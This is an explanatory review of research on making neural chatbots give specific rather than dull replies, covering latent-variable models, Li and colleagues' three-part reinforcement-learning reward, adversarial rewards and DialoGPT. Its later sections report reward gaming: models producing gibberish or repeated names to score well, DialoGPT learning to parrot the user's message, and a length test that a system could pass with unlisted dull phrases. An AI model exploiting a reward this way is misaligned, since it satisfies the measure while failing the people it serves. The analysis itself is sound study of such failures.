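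Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, added a training task in which the network predicts, from the latent variable $z$ and the conversation, which words the reply will contain, regardless of their order. The network sees none of the reply's earlier words in this task, so it has to put information about the whole reply into $z$. Zhao and colleagues trained on telephone conversations, drew $z$ at random and generated each reply with greedy search, so all the variety came from $z$. They report significantly more diverse replies than from an ordinary network that sampled word by word.

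Jiang and de Rijke objected that such methods bypass the problem by adding randomness, leaving the underlying network as prone to dull replies as before. The objection is a good one if the network's probabilities cause the dullness, but if the cause is always choosing the most probable sentence, then choosing a meaning at random addresses it. This also avoids some of the jumbled sentences that word-by-word sampling produces, because the words are still those the network rates most probable.

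A more explicit plan can also help. A review by Serban and colleagues describes a network that first writes a sequence of nouns and then a reply based on them. On technical support chats, five evaluators gave it 1.32 out of 4 for relevance and 3.48 for fluency, against 1.01 and 2.98 for a similar network without the plan. Serban and colleagues suggested that better architectures might make hand-written rewards unnecessary, but *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019) combined the two, starting with the latent-variable network and training it on rewards.

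### What raters preferred

In several of these experiments, people compared replies from the changed network with those from an ordinary one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Change | Chose changed network | Chose ordinary network | Basis for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-aware loss | 38.6% | 21.5% | Relevance, interest and grammar |
| One round of deletion | 62% | 38% | Quality |
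| Deletion with the selector | 64% | 28% | Quality |
| Latent variable, short conversations | 42.0% | 31.9% | Appropriateness |
| Latent variable, long conversations | 41.5% | 29.4% | Appropriateness |

The data and the ordinary networks differed between comparisons, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. The frequency-aware and latent-variable networks also started from a trained ordinary network and received further training, which may explain part of their lead. The latent-variable comparisons used a network of the same design without $z$. As reported earlier, a simpler ordinary network beat the latent-variable network on short conversations.

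None of these ratings separates specificity from relevance, so a lively reply can win even if it is slightly off topic. For the networks trained after data was deleted, raters compared only the first two and the selector, so nobody measured how far relevance had fallen by the eighth network.

### How much specificity people liked

In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues controlled the specificity of replies directly and had people chat with the resulting models. They measured specificity by how rare a reply's words are. A word's rareness is $\log(R/c)$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where $R$ is the number of replies in the data and $c$ is the number that contain the word. This only approximates specificity, since a rare word may have nothing to do with the message.

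One study controlled the rareness of the words in replies in two ways. The first method adds a multiple of each word's rareness to that word's log-probability during beam search. The second sorts the training replies into ten levels of rareness and trains the network with the level as an extra input, so that a user can later request a level.

The first method allows extreme settings. The unadjusted network's reply to a message about someone studying law was "That sounds like a lot of fun!" At a weight of 7, the reply included "majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it was gibberish. The second method had a narrower range, but its replies nearly always made sense.

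More than 100 people rated each setting after a six-turn conversation. The scores below run from 1 to 4, are adjusted for strict and lenient raters, and have an uncertainty of about 0.1.

| Weight on rare words | Average rareness | Engaging | Interesting | Fluent | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
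| 4 | 0.21 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 2.87 |
| Human partner | 0.21 | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.68 |

Engagement peaked when the network's words were about as rare as those in human conversations. Fluency and sense were already falling by then, and they fell faster beyond that point. By a weight of 8, the network was no more engaging than one forced to be extremely bland. In the unlikelihood results, the middle settings also did best.

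Stopping the network from repeating itself across turns raised engagement from 2.29 to 2.82. Making its replies more specific added a modest 0.14 points, which is close to the uncertainty. All the settings in the table include the correction for repetition.

The results also depended on how people judged the chatbots. When See and colleagues showed people two finished conversations and asked which chatbot was more interesting, 75.5% chose the version with a weight of 4 over the unadjusted network, and 84.1% chose the version with a weight of 6. People who had chatted with the two adjusted versions rated them equally interesting but found the one with a weight of 6 less sensible. A training signal based only on side-by-side judgements of interest would have favoured that less sensible version.

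See and colleagues also tried to make replies more relevant by favouring words similar in meaning to the other person's last line. With a mild setting, the model seemed to them less likely to ignore the user, but raters scored it slightly lower for listening (3.13 against 3.21) and clearly lower for making sense (3.41 against 3.70). The setting also made the model use rarer words. They suspected that ordinary users mind slightly nonsensical replies more than researchers do, and mind generic ones less.

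## A hand-written reward against dull replies

The methods described so far judge a reply by how well it fits the message or by the words it contains. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) also judged a reply by what was likely to come next. They argued that "I don't know" is a bad action because "it closes the conversation down".

Li and colleagues give an example in which two copies of a system that reorders candidate replies by mutual information talk to each other. One copy asks how old the other is, the other says 16, and the first repeats "16?" The second says it doesn't know what the first is talking about, the first answers that the second doesn't know what it is saying, and they keep repeating these two lines. The researchers blame the line that started the loop because it offered no way to continue, and they point to a similar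 rule in improvisational comedy, where performers answer each other with "yes, and". In another example, the copies keep telling each other "See you later."

These loops show that reordering had not kept conversations going. They are weaker evidence about conversations with people, because a person who hears "I don't know" can change the subject.

Researchers had long used reinforcement learning in dialogue systems that perform a task, such as booking a flight, where success is fairly easy to define. Casual conversation has no such goal. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey that two of the 2016 paper's six authors co-wrote, calls the paper the first attempt to apply reinforcement learning to a chatbot that writes its own replies word by word, and says the main difficulty was finding an effective reward.

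### Three rewards

The reward for a reply has three parts. In the formulas below, $y$ is the new reply, $x$ is the line it answers, and $u$ is the same speaker's previous line. Vertical bars around a line stand for its number of words.

The first part, ease of answering, depends on how likely the other speaker is to respond with a dull phrase. Li and colleagues wrote a list $S$ of eight such phrases, including "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about":

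$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{|s|}\log p(s \mid y)$$

The probabilities come from a likelihood-trained network that stays fixed. If the words of the dull phrases have a typical probability of 0.4 after a reply, the reward is 0.92. If their typical probability is 0.1, the reward is 2.30.

This formula penalises lines that are likely to draw one of the eight phrases from the other speaker. "I don't know" therefore gets a low score only if the fixed network tends to answer it with another phrase from the list, as the copies did in the loop about being 16.

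The fixed network also gives a doubtful measure of how easy a message is to answer. The network in the 2015 mutual information paper ranked "I don't know" as the top reply to "What is your name?", so by this measure the question is hard, although almost anyone could answer it.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that eight phrases cannot cover every dull reply. But they expected a system that produces fewer of the listed phrases to produce fewer other dull replies too, because the network represents many dull replies by similar lists of numbers.

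The second part, information flow, penalises speakers for repeating themselves. The network's first half turns each line into a list of numbers, $h$, and the reward compares the lists for the speaker's last two lines:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_u, h_y)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they become unrelated. Two identical lines therefore get a reward of 0, while a cosine of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69.

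As printed, the formula fails when the cosine is zero or negative, because neither has a real logarithm. Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, repeats it unchanged. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* avoids this by first passing the cosine through a function whose output lies between 0 and 1. This also keeps the reward between 0.31 and 1.31, whereas the original reward grows without limit as the cosine falls toward zero.

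The third part, semantic coherence, is meant to stop the system from earning high rewards with ungrammatical or irrelevant lines:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid u, x) + \frac{1}{|x|}\log p_{\text{back}}(x \mid y)$$

The second term uses a reverse network to measure how well the reply predicts the line before it. Apart from the division by length, the sum ranks replies the same way as the mutual information score with $\lambda = 0.5$. The sum's first term is still the quantity that likelihood training raises.

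The total reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$$

With these weights, halving the typical word probability of the dull phrases adds 0.17 to the reward, while halving the typical word probability of the reply itself subtracts 0.35. If the 2015 network's scores are averages per word, "I don't know" would score 0.32 higher than "My name is Robert" on the likelihood term alone, and the other terms would have to make up that difference. The reverse probability, which Li had already used to reorder candidates, acts most directly against saying "I don't know".

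The original information flow formula can also outweigh coherence. After weighting, a reply with a cosine of 0.01 scores 1.15 higher than an exact repetition, which is enough to offset a tenfold drop in the typical probability of the reply's words.

### Policy gradient

A reward is a number that rates the network's own reply, rather than a human reply for the network to imitate. Li and colleagues used these numbers to train the network with policy gradient, which makes sampled replies more or less probable depending on their reward. The "policy" is the network's set of probabilities for possible replies.

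Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability of a reply under a network whose internal numbers are $\theta$. The average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y)$$

To raise it, the program needs to know how the average would change if it adjusted $\theta$ slightly. Since $\nabla p_\theta(y) = p_\theta(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)$, the answer is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)$$

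The right-hand side is an average over the network's own replies, so the program can estimate it by sampling a few of them. For each sample, it calculates which adjustment to the network would make that reply more probable and multiplies the adjustment by the reward. It does not have to calculate how the reward would change if the reply were slightly different, so the reward can be any number, including a person's rating.

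Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this family of methods the name REINFORCE and proved that the average adjustment points towards a higher average reward. The proof also allows the program to subtract a number $b$, called a baseline, from every reward. As *Teaching Machines to Converse* explains, the subtraction leaves the average adjustment unchanged because the probabilities of all replies always add up to 1:

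$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,b\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward is useful because a single sample can otherwise move the network in the wrong direction. Suppose a network gives a dull reply and a specific one a 50% probability each, and their rewards are −3 and −2. Without a baseline, sampling the specific reply makes it less probable, because its reward is negative. Over many samples, the network still comes to favour the specific reply, because the dull one is penalised more, but learning is slow and erratic. With a baseline of −2.5, the rewards become −0.5 and +0.5, and either sample moves the network towards the specific reply. The example is realistic because sums of log-probabilities, such as the coherence reward, are always negative.

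Williams's guarantee holds only if the baseline doesn't depend on the output the network just sampled. Li and colleagues describe a separate network that calculates the baseline from both the message and the generated reply. Taken literally, this breaks the condition. If the second network learned to predict every reward exactly, the difference between reward and baseline would always be zero and training would stop. The description may be loose, since a baseline for each word that used only the earlier words would meet the condition.

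It is also hard to tell which words earned the reward. In a simulated dialogue, Li and colleagues add up the rewards for all the turns and use the total to adjust every word in every turn, so a good question followed by three poor lines gets the same total as those lines. Such errors average out over enough dialogues, but *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* argues that rewards based on several turns are especially hard to learn this way. Its network chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000, whereas a program learning to play an Atari game chooses among tens of actions.

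### From imitation to self-play

Li and colleagues trained their system in three stages. They compared the approach to AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned to imitate human moves and then improved by playing against itself.

1. They trained an ordinary network on about 80 million pairs from OpenSubtitles. Its input was the previous two lines, and its target was the next line.
2. They continued training with the mutual information score as the reward. The network sampled candidate replies, and fixed forward and reverse networks scored them. At first, only the last words of a reply learned from the reward, while the earlier words still learned from the human reply. The rewarded part gradually grew to include the whole reply.
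3. They let two simulated speakers talk to each other and trained on the three-part reward. The dialogues began with two turns and grew to at most five.

They added the second stage because an ordinary network's samples are often dull. If self-play had started from that network, the system would have had few interesting replies to learn from. Policy gradient can only make a good reply more probable after the network has sampled it.

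The number of possible dialogues limited the third stage. With five candidates at each turn, a five-turn dialogue can go $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways. Longer dialogues may not have helped much anyway. Three years later, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* used self-play with only three turns per speaker, because longer simulated conversations tended to degenerate and wander off topic.

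The second speaker's identity is not entirely clear. The 2016 paper describes both speakers' lines as actions of one policy, but *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* says that a standard likelihood-trained network played the user. In either case, the system learned to talk to a network, and the ease-of-answering reward measured how easy a line was for a network to answer.

Li and colleagues also selected the opening messages for self-play. From 10 million subtitle lines, they kept the 800,000 least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about" from the network. They wanted to exclude openings such as "why?", which give a speaker little to respond to. This made self-play more productive, but the system practised on the messages that were least prone to dull replies in the first place.

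### Longer and more varied dialogues

The trained system held longer simulated conversations and gave more varied replies than either comparison system. The mutual information system in the table reorders a list of candidate replies, as in the 2015 work.

| System | Average simulated turns | distinct-1 | distinct-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
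| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
| Trained on rewards | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

For the variety scores, the reward-trained network generated replies using ordinary beam search with a beam size of ten and no reordering. Training on rewards, unlike reordering, had changed which replies the network gave the highest probability, so even a search for the most probable replies returned more varied ones.

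The table doesn't show which rewards were responsible for the gains. The final network was trained in two rounds, first on mutual information alone and then on all three rewards. Li and colleagues don't report results for the network after the first round, or for self-play with one of the rewards removed. Some of the lead over the reordering system could therefore come from training on mutual information instead of using it to reorder a finished list of replies.

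Li and colleagues mention BLEU only in a footnote, because they were not trying to predict the human reply. They consider it unsurprising that reward training lowered the score, since it moved the network away from likelihood. But the reward-trained network still scored above the ordinary one, which was trained only on likelihood. These differences are hard to interpret because each of the 2,500 messages had only one human reference and all three scores were below 1.5.

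Human judges compared the reward-trained system with the mutual information system in three ways. Three people judged each item.

| Judges compared | Items | Preferred reward-trained | Preferred mutual information | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 500 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to respond to | 500 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn simulated dialogue | 200 | 72% | 12% | 16% |

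Li and colleagues did not consider the improvement on single replies significant, which they had expected because they had trained the system for long-term reward. The result on ease of answering is more informative, because the training formula relied on a network's probabilities, yet human judges also found the resulting replies easier to respond to. The instructions, which the dissertation reproduces, offered judges a bonus for consistent answers. This may have affected the margin by encouraging them to look for an obvious cue, such as a question mark.

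The 72% preference in comparisons of whole dialogues is the strongest result in the paper, but the judges were reading conversations between programs. A dialogue in which both speakers keep saying "See you later" is easy to beat. Reducing repetition also mattered more than specificity in See and colleagues' experiments, so the 72% may reflect the absence of loops more than the content of the replies.

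### A test that resembles the reward

The test of dialogue length ended a conversation when a speaker gave a dull reply or when two consecutive lines from the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. The program recognised dull replies by matching them against a list of eight phrases. Li and colleagues also kept every dialogue below eight turns.

Both stopping rules closely match parts of the reward. Ease of answering lowers the chance that the other speaker says one of eight listed phrases, and information flow penalises similar consecutive lines from the same speaker. Li and colleagues don't say whether the stopping rule for dull replies used the same list, but its list also has eight phrases and targets the same kind of reply. The system could therefore do well on this test by replacing the listed phrases with unlisted ones that were just as dull. Li and colleagues admit that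 the matching produces both false positives and false negatives, but say it works well in practice.

The overlap doesn't account for all the improvement. Reordering by mutual information uses no list of phrases, yet it raised the average from 2.68 to 3.40 turns, which is 40% of the total gain. The judges' preferences didn't depend on the list either. Still, the average of 4.48 turns measures how long the system avoided certain failures, and a conversation could last that long without being interesting.

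The new system also postponed dull phrases more than it eliminated them. Li and colleagues' two main examples of its dialogues both reach "I don't know what you are talking about", on the fifth turn in one and the seventh in the other. In the first, the line answers "What made you think so?", and the other speaker then says "You don't know what you are saying." The older system had got stuck in this same exchange. The dialogues also averaged only 4.48 turns out of a possible seven, so at least a third of them must have ended early because of a dull phrase or a repetition.

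A later experiment better shows what happens to phrases outside the list. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Modeling Chit-Chat Dialog With Discrete Attributes*, Sankar and Ravi (2019) used the ease-of-answering reward on its own, again with film subtitles. Their system used rewards to choose the type of the next reply, such as a question, an agreement or an apology, rather than its words. A network then wrote a reply of that type. They chose this design because training is unstable when policy gradient has to choose among so many words, and the network can lose some of the natural language it learned earlier.

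They reported how often eight common phrases appeared before and after reward training.

| Phrase | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't understand why" | 15.64% | 0% |
| "I don't know how" | 13.97% | 0% |
| "Thank you so much" | 7.32% | 7.56% |
| "I would love to see" | 5.65% | 0.66% |
| "I don't want to" | 3.99% | 1.66% |
| "I don't know why" | 3.66% | 0% |
| "I have no idea" | 3.33% | 4.31% |
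| "I would love to be" | 2.21% | 0.99% |

Sankar and Ravi say they did not penalise three of these phrases, "I would love to see", "I would love to be" and "I don't want to". Together, the three phrases fell from 11.9% to 3.3%, which supports Li and colleagues' expectation that the effect would spread beyond the list. But the effect may instead have spread because the system stopped choosing a certain type of reply, which would make every phrase of that type rarer whether or not the network represents the phrases by similar numbers.

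"I have no idea" became more common, even though it means almost the same as the phrases that disappeared. The replies still improved overall. Distinct-2 rose from 0.018 to 0.033, and judges found the new replies more relevant in 43% of comparisons and less relevant in 27%.

### Questions, loops and changes of topic

Li and colleagues noticed that their reward-trained system tended to end its replies with a question, which hands the conversation back to the user. When asked how old it was, it replied "I'm 16, why are you asking?", while the mutual information system replied only "I'm 16." When asked for its full name, the reward-trained system asked for the user's. In the paper's random sample of nine replies, four of the reward-trained system's replies end with a question, compared with one of the mutual information system's.

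Some of these questions are specific to the message, but others would fit almost anywhere. The system answered "I don't want to go home tonight" with "Why?" and "We'd have to talk to him" with "About what?" Both replies are reasonable and keep the conversation going. But "Why?" is also close to a generic reply, since it can follow most statements. Li and colleagues had excluded it as an opening message because it was unclear how a dialogue could continue from it.

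The formulas don't obviously explain this habit. None has a term for questions, and one might expect the ease-of-answering reward to discourage them, because likelihood-trained networks often answer questions with "I don't know". Perhaps the questions that remained were ones often answered in the subtitles used to train the fixed network. Li and colleagues do not test this.

The system also got stuck in longer loops. In the paper's example, one speaker asks the other's name, learns that it is Daniel, and asks how old he is. Daniel replies, "Twelve. What's your name?" The first speaker is also called Daniel and is also twelve. The conversation then repeats the same three lines, with the speakers swapping roles each time.

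Li and colleagues attribute such loops to the short history that the system considers. The information flow reward compares a line only with the same speaker's previous one, and here those two lines always differ. The length test also misses the loop, because no line is a listed dull phrase and no speaker says nearly the same thing twice in a row. It would let this dialogue run to its limit and count it as a success. Human judges would also have had trouble spotting the loop, because the only complete line repeated in the first five turns is the answer "Daniel".

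As another side effect, the system sometimes moved to a less relevant topic, which Li and colleagues describe as a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* explains that the rewards for ease of answering and information flow favour conversations that keep introducing new material and changing the subject, until a user can no longer follow them. The coherence reward was supposed to balance this, but with the information flow formula as printed, a sufficiently unrelated line could gain more from its novelty than it lost in coherence.

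Li and colleagues acknowledged that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that the system should ideally receive its rewards from people. *Teaching Machines to Converse* adds that human rewards would be expensive and hard to collect at scale. Li next proposed training a second network to replace the human judge.

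## Other rewards for specific replies, and how models exploited them

A program can score replies in place of a human judge at almost no cost. Researchers tried many such scores between 2016 and 2021. For most of them, the easiest way for a model to get the highest score is to produce replies that nobody would want.

### Rare words

In *An Attentional Neural Conversation Model with Improved Specificity*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2016) rewarded replies for containing rare words. They trained a network on 141,204 help-desk chats about Office and Windows and measured a word's rarity by its inverse document frequency, $\log(N/n(w))$, where $N$ is the number of sentences in the data and $n(w)$ is the number that contain the word $w$. With natural logarithms, a word found in half of all sentences scores 0.69, and a word found in one sentence in a thousand scores 6.91. A reply's score is the average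 over its words. See and colleagues later used the same measure of rarity, but they counted replies instead of sentences and rescaled the scores.

Yao and colleagues reranked candidate replies by adding this score, weighted by 0.035, to each reply's average log-probability. They also tried the score as a training reward.

| System | BLEU | Average rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.42 | 2.35 |
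| Ordinary network, sampling | 7.02 | 2.76 |
| Reordering by mutual information | 11.47 | 2.37 |
| Reordering by rarity | 11.43 | 2.83 |
| Training on rarity | 11.70 | 2.40 |

Reordering took the average above the 2.74 of the training data without lowering BLEU. Training on the same score raised it by only 0.05, and the update rule probably explains why:

$$\big(r(\hat{y}) - b\big)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

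The reward $r$ is calculated for the network's own reply $\hat{y}$, but the update changes the probability of the human reply $y$. In standard policy gradient, the two are the same reply. The experiments set the baseline $b$ to 1.0, so the bracket was usually positive and training was close to ordinary likelihood training with uneven weights. The rule does not make a reply full of rare words more probable, so the network had little opportunity to exploit the reward.

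This score ignores the message, so a model could exploit it. The score is also an average, so a reply consisting of one very rare word beats any normal sentence. Pushing a model towards rare words can produce gibberish, as See and colleagues found when they strongly favoured such words during decoding. Other simple scores also failed. When the researchers strongly favoured words related to the message, the model answered a question about getting coffee with "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." Favouring question words could produce "Who? When? How?"

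### Replies that pass for human

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, trained a second network, a classifier, to provide the reward. It receives a conversation with its latest reply and estimates the probability that a human wrote the reply. This reward is used to train the network that writes the replies. The selector for the data-distillation networks had a similar reward, but it could only pick one of eight finished networks.

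Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier gets five updates to learn to separate human replies from the chatbot's current ones, then the chatbot gets one policy gradient update that makes its higher-scoring replies more probable. If the chatbot overuses a phrase, the classifier should learn to associate that phrase with machines, so nobody has to write a list of dull phrases.

Suppose that people give a reply with probability $p$ and the chatbot gives it with probability $q$. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of human and machine replies would output

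$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

If people say "I don't know" 2% of the time and the chatbot always says it, the reward for that reply is about 0.02. The reward rises to 0.5 once the chatbot also says it 2% of the time, and when every other reply also matches its human frequency, the chatbot can't increase its reward any further. Training therefore ideally ends at the human distribution of replies, which is also the target of likelihood training. A decoder that picks the most probable reply from that distribution could still return "I don't know".

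Li and colleagues also tried giving each word its own reward. If the chatbot answers "What's your name?" with "I don't know", one low score for the whole reply discourages "I" as much as "know", although "I" could also have begun "I am John". To score each word, they had the chatbot complete the reply from that point five times and averaged the classifier's scores.

Training on the reward alone was unstable, and the chatbot's perplexity rose sharply after a few hours. Li and colleagues explain that once the classifier recognises every machine reply, the chatbot learns that its replies are bad but gets no example of a good one. They therefore alternated training on the new reward with likelihood training on human replies.

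The researchers trained a separate evaluator to tell human from machine replies and measured how often each system fooled it. A perfect system would fool it half the time. Because a system could also fool the evaluator by giving random replies, they measured how accurately an evaluator could tell the system's replies from randomly chosen human ones.

| System | Fooled the evaluator | Told apart from random replies |
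|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Greedy search | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Reordering by mutual information | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |
| Classifier reward, whole reply | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Classifier reward, each word | 0.098 | 0.952 |

Replies sampled from the ordinary network fooled the evaluator almost four times as often as those from the best adversarially trained system. This suggests that the evaluator relied heavily on the unnatural regularity of replies chosen for being most probable, which the new reward had barely reduced. Sampling didn't necessarily make a better chatbot, since sampled replies were sometimes incoherent.

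Human judges were more favourable, preferring the adversarially trained system to the mutual information system for 62% of single replies and the reverse for 18%. For three-turn simulated dialogues, the figures were 72% and 10%. The three-part reward of 2016 had brought no significant gain on single replies. But for the 2017 system, Li and colleagues also discouraged dull replies in other ways. They removed training replies of fewer than five words, gave dull examples less weight and penalised repeated words. They did the same for the ordinary networks, so the reward may still explain the difference between the systems, but not all the variety in the replies. Some replies were still generic. For example, the system with word-level rewards answered "maybe his eyes were too big for his stomach" with "I don't think so."

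The reward can also lead the chatbot to repeat itself. While the classifier stays fixed, the chatbot earns the most by always giving whichever reply scores highest. The classifier should then learn to recognise that reply, but the chatbot can switch to repeating another one. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018) warn in *Dialogue Generation* that the chatbot may prefer general replies, give the same reply to every message, or settle on a single ungrammatical sentence.

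To fix this, they added the entropy of the chatbot's choices to the objective, with a weight $\lambda$. For whole replies, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. If two replies have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the better one is about 2.7 times as probable. Without the entropy term, the best policy would always choose the better one. They also trained a reward model that scores each word directly. They left distinct-n out of their results because it disagreed with their human ratings.

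Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, trained a Transformer on DailyDialog with Li and colleagues' adversarial reward and found that the reward did not make its replies more varied. Distinct-2 fell from 0.063 to 0.060, and human ratings of diversity from 3.05 to 2.91 out of 5. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the chatbot was giving only a few kinds of reply.

### Informative and diverse replies

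Replies can be varied without being informative. In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) give the example of a chatbot that alternates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you". A chatbot that always says "I like music" and never "I like jazz" is, in their terms, informative but not diverse.

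They used a separate term for each quality. An adversarial term pushed the replies towards the variety of human ones, and a second term, with a weight of 0.1, rewarded replies from which a reverse network could predict the message. A small amount of likelihood training kept the process stable. In an extended version, they trained the reverse network in the same way as the chatbot, because it too can predict the same bland message for many replies.

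On Reddit conversations, the adversarial term alone raised distinct-2 from 0.153 to 0.199. Adding the information term brought it to 0.205, and the extended version reached 0.220, still far below the 0.616 of human replies. BLEU changed little. For 600 messages, seven judges compared each pair of replies. They judged the extended version's replies more informative than those chosen by mutual-information reordering, by 51.6% to 48.4%, and found no real difference in relevance. They preferred human replies to the extended version's by 61.5% to 38.5%.

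In the samples, a reply can look specific without making sense. When asked "Why would he throw a lighter at you?", the ordinary network answered "I don't know", while the network with the information term answered "Though he didn't use a potato."

### Similarity and good mood

In 2018, Zhang, Lan and colleagues rewarded replies for being similar to the message in *Reinforcing Coherence for Sequence to Sequence Model in Dialogue Generation*. One version averaged the numerical representations of the words in each and took the cosine between the two averages. Others used a trained matching network or the probability of the message given the reply. To support the idea, they reported that replies with higher human grades were more similar to the message. The link was weak, with an average similarity of 60.2% for the worst of five grades, 57.4% for the next and 66.4% for the best.

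In a footnote, they explain that they left exact copies out of this calculation because a copy has perfect similarity but would probably get a low grade. The reward had no such exception. Training on it still improved the average human grade on Weibo posts, from 2.78 to between 3.08 and 3.30. But one of the trained matching networks, which looks for similar words in the two texts, led the chatbot to answer a post about a dunk by the basketball player Dwyane Wade with "Wade, Wade, Wade".

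*Exploring Implicit Feedback for Open Domain Conversation Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) added scores for stance, sentiment and stalemate to the 2016 reward, aiming to keep conversations positive and prevent them from stalling. The paper calls these scores feedback, but the program computed them from the chatbot's own candidate replies, not from anything a user said.

The stalemate score penalised replies that a classifier linked to stalled conversations, as well as 12 listed words. The sentiment score was

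$$f(y)\,\big[\log p(y \mid u, x) + \log p_{\text{back}}(x \mid y)\big]$$

where $x$ is the line being answered, $u$ is the line before it, and $f(y)$ runs from −2 for a very negative reply to 2 for a very positive one. As printed, this formula rewards the wrong replies. Both logarithms are negative, so if they add up to −10, a very positive reply scores −20 and a very negative one scores 20. Among negative replies, the least probable would score highest. The published dialogues are cheerful, so the program presumably worked differently.

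Simulated conversations on film subtitles lengthened from 4.38 to 4.64 turns. Judges comparing single replies called 73% to 78% of the pairs ties. In live chats, three people rated their satisfaction with the new system 2.30 out of 4, against 1.97 for the 2016 method, and talked to it for longer. But in the paper's sample dialogue, two copies move from "You're welcome xoxo" to "You're the best!" and "I like you too" before they start repeating themselves. These lines have positive sentiment and don't sound like a stalemate, but they are still generic, because they would fit almost any friendly conversation.

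### DialoGPT and the parrot

DialoGPT, which Zhang and colleagues trained on Reddit in 2019, provides the clearest comparison because they used one score, the reverse model's $p(x \mid y)$, both to choose replies and to train the model. Using this score to choose among 16 samples made replies more varied than greedy search did, but slightly lowered BLEU.

They had already removed many bland replies from the training data, so the results below reflect some filtering. Their filter deleted an exchange if 90% of the reply's three-word sequences each occurred more than 1,000 times, which removed about 1% of the data.

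| Replies from the medium-sized model | distinct-2 | BLEU | METEOR | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.263 | 4.56 | 9.81 | 12.2 |
| Beam search | 0.487 | 7.92 | 10.74 | 11.3 |
| Best of 16 samples by $p(x \mid y)$ | 0.456 | 3.94 | 11.23 | 17.2 |
| Human replies | 0.630 | 7.48 | 10.64 | 13.1 |

Beam search scored even higher on variety than the reordered samples, partly because its replies were shorter and distinct-2 tends to fall as the amount of text grows. But judges preferred the model's ordinary replies to those from beam search. They also rated the reordered replies more human-like than real human replies, by 50% to 46%. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to odd human replies and internet memes unfamiliar to the judges.

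The model was then trained on the same score with policy gradient, and it learned to repeat the user's message. The reward on held-out messages, the usual measure of whether training is working, rose steadily and so did not reveal the problem.

Repeating the message is close to the best possible strategy for this reward. Mutual information can be written as

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The users determine $H(X)$, the variety of their messages. The model can affect only $H(X \mid Y)$, the uncertainty about the message that remains once the reply is known. This uncertainty cannot be negative, and it is zero if every reply copies the message exactly.

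A good answer leaves some uncertainty about which message it answers. "The shop opens at nine" could follow "When does the shop open?", "What time does the shop open?" or "Is the shop open at eight?" If these were the only possible messages and were equally likely, the right one would have a probability of one third and a log-probability of −1.10. A reply that copies the question can bring the probability close to 1 and the log-probability close to 0. The reverse model was trained on real conversations, in which exact copies are rare, so it may not score a copy that highly, but shared words are strong evidence of the original message, and a copy contains all of them.

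Zhang and colleagues called parroting a local optimum and suspected that Transformers fall into it because they are so flexible, since the older type of network had not behaved this way. But if a copy earns nearly the highest score available, parroting is close to the global optimum and the problem is the reward itself. The flexibility of Transformers may explain the difference, but the earlier experiments also included terms on which copies score badly, because people seldom repeat a message word for word. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues had combined the reverse probability with an adversarial term and some likelihood training, and Li and colleagues' 2016 reward included the reply's own likelihood. The DialoGPT paper describes no such term.

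### Choosing a reply and training on its score

When a program only chooses among sampled replies, the number of samples limits how much a bad score can affect its output. A copy of the message can be chosen only if it is among the 16 samples, so its chance of being chosen is at most 16 times its chance of appearing in a single sample. If DialoGPT repeated a message once in 10,000 samples, reordering would send a copy at most 16 times in 10,000 replies.

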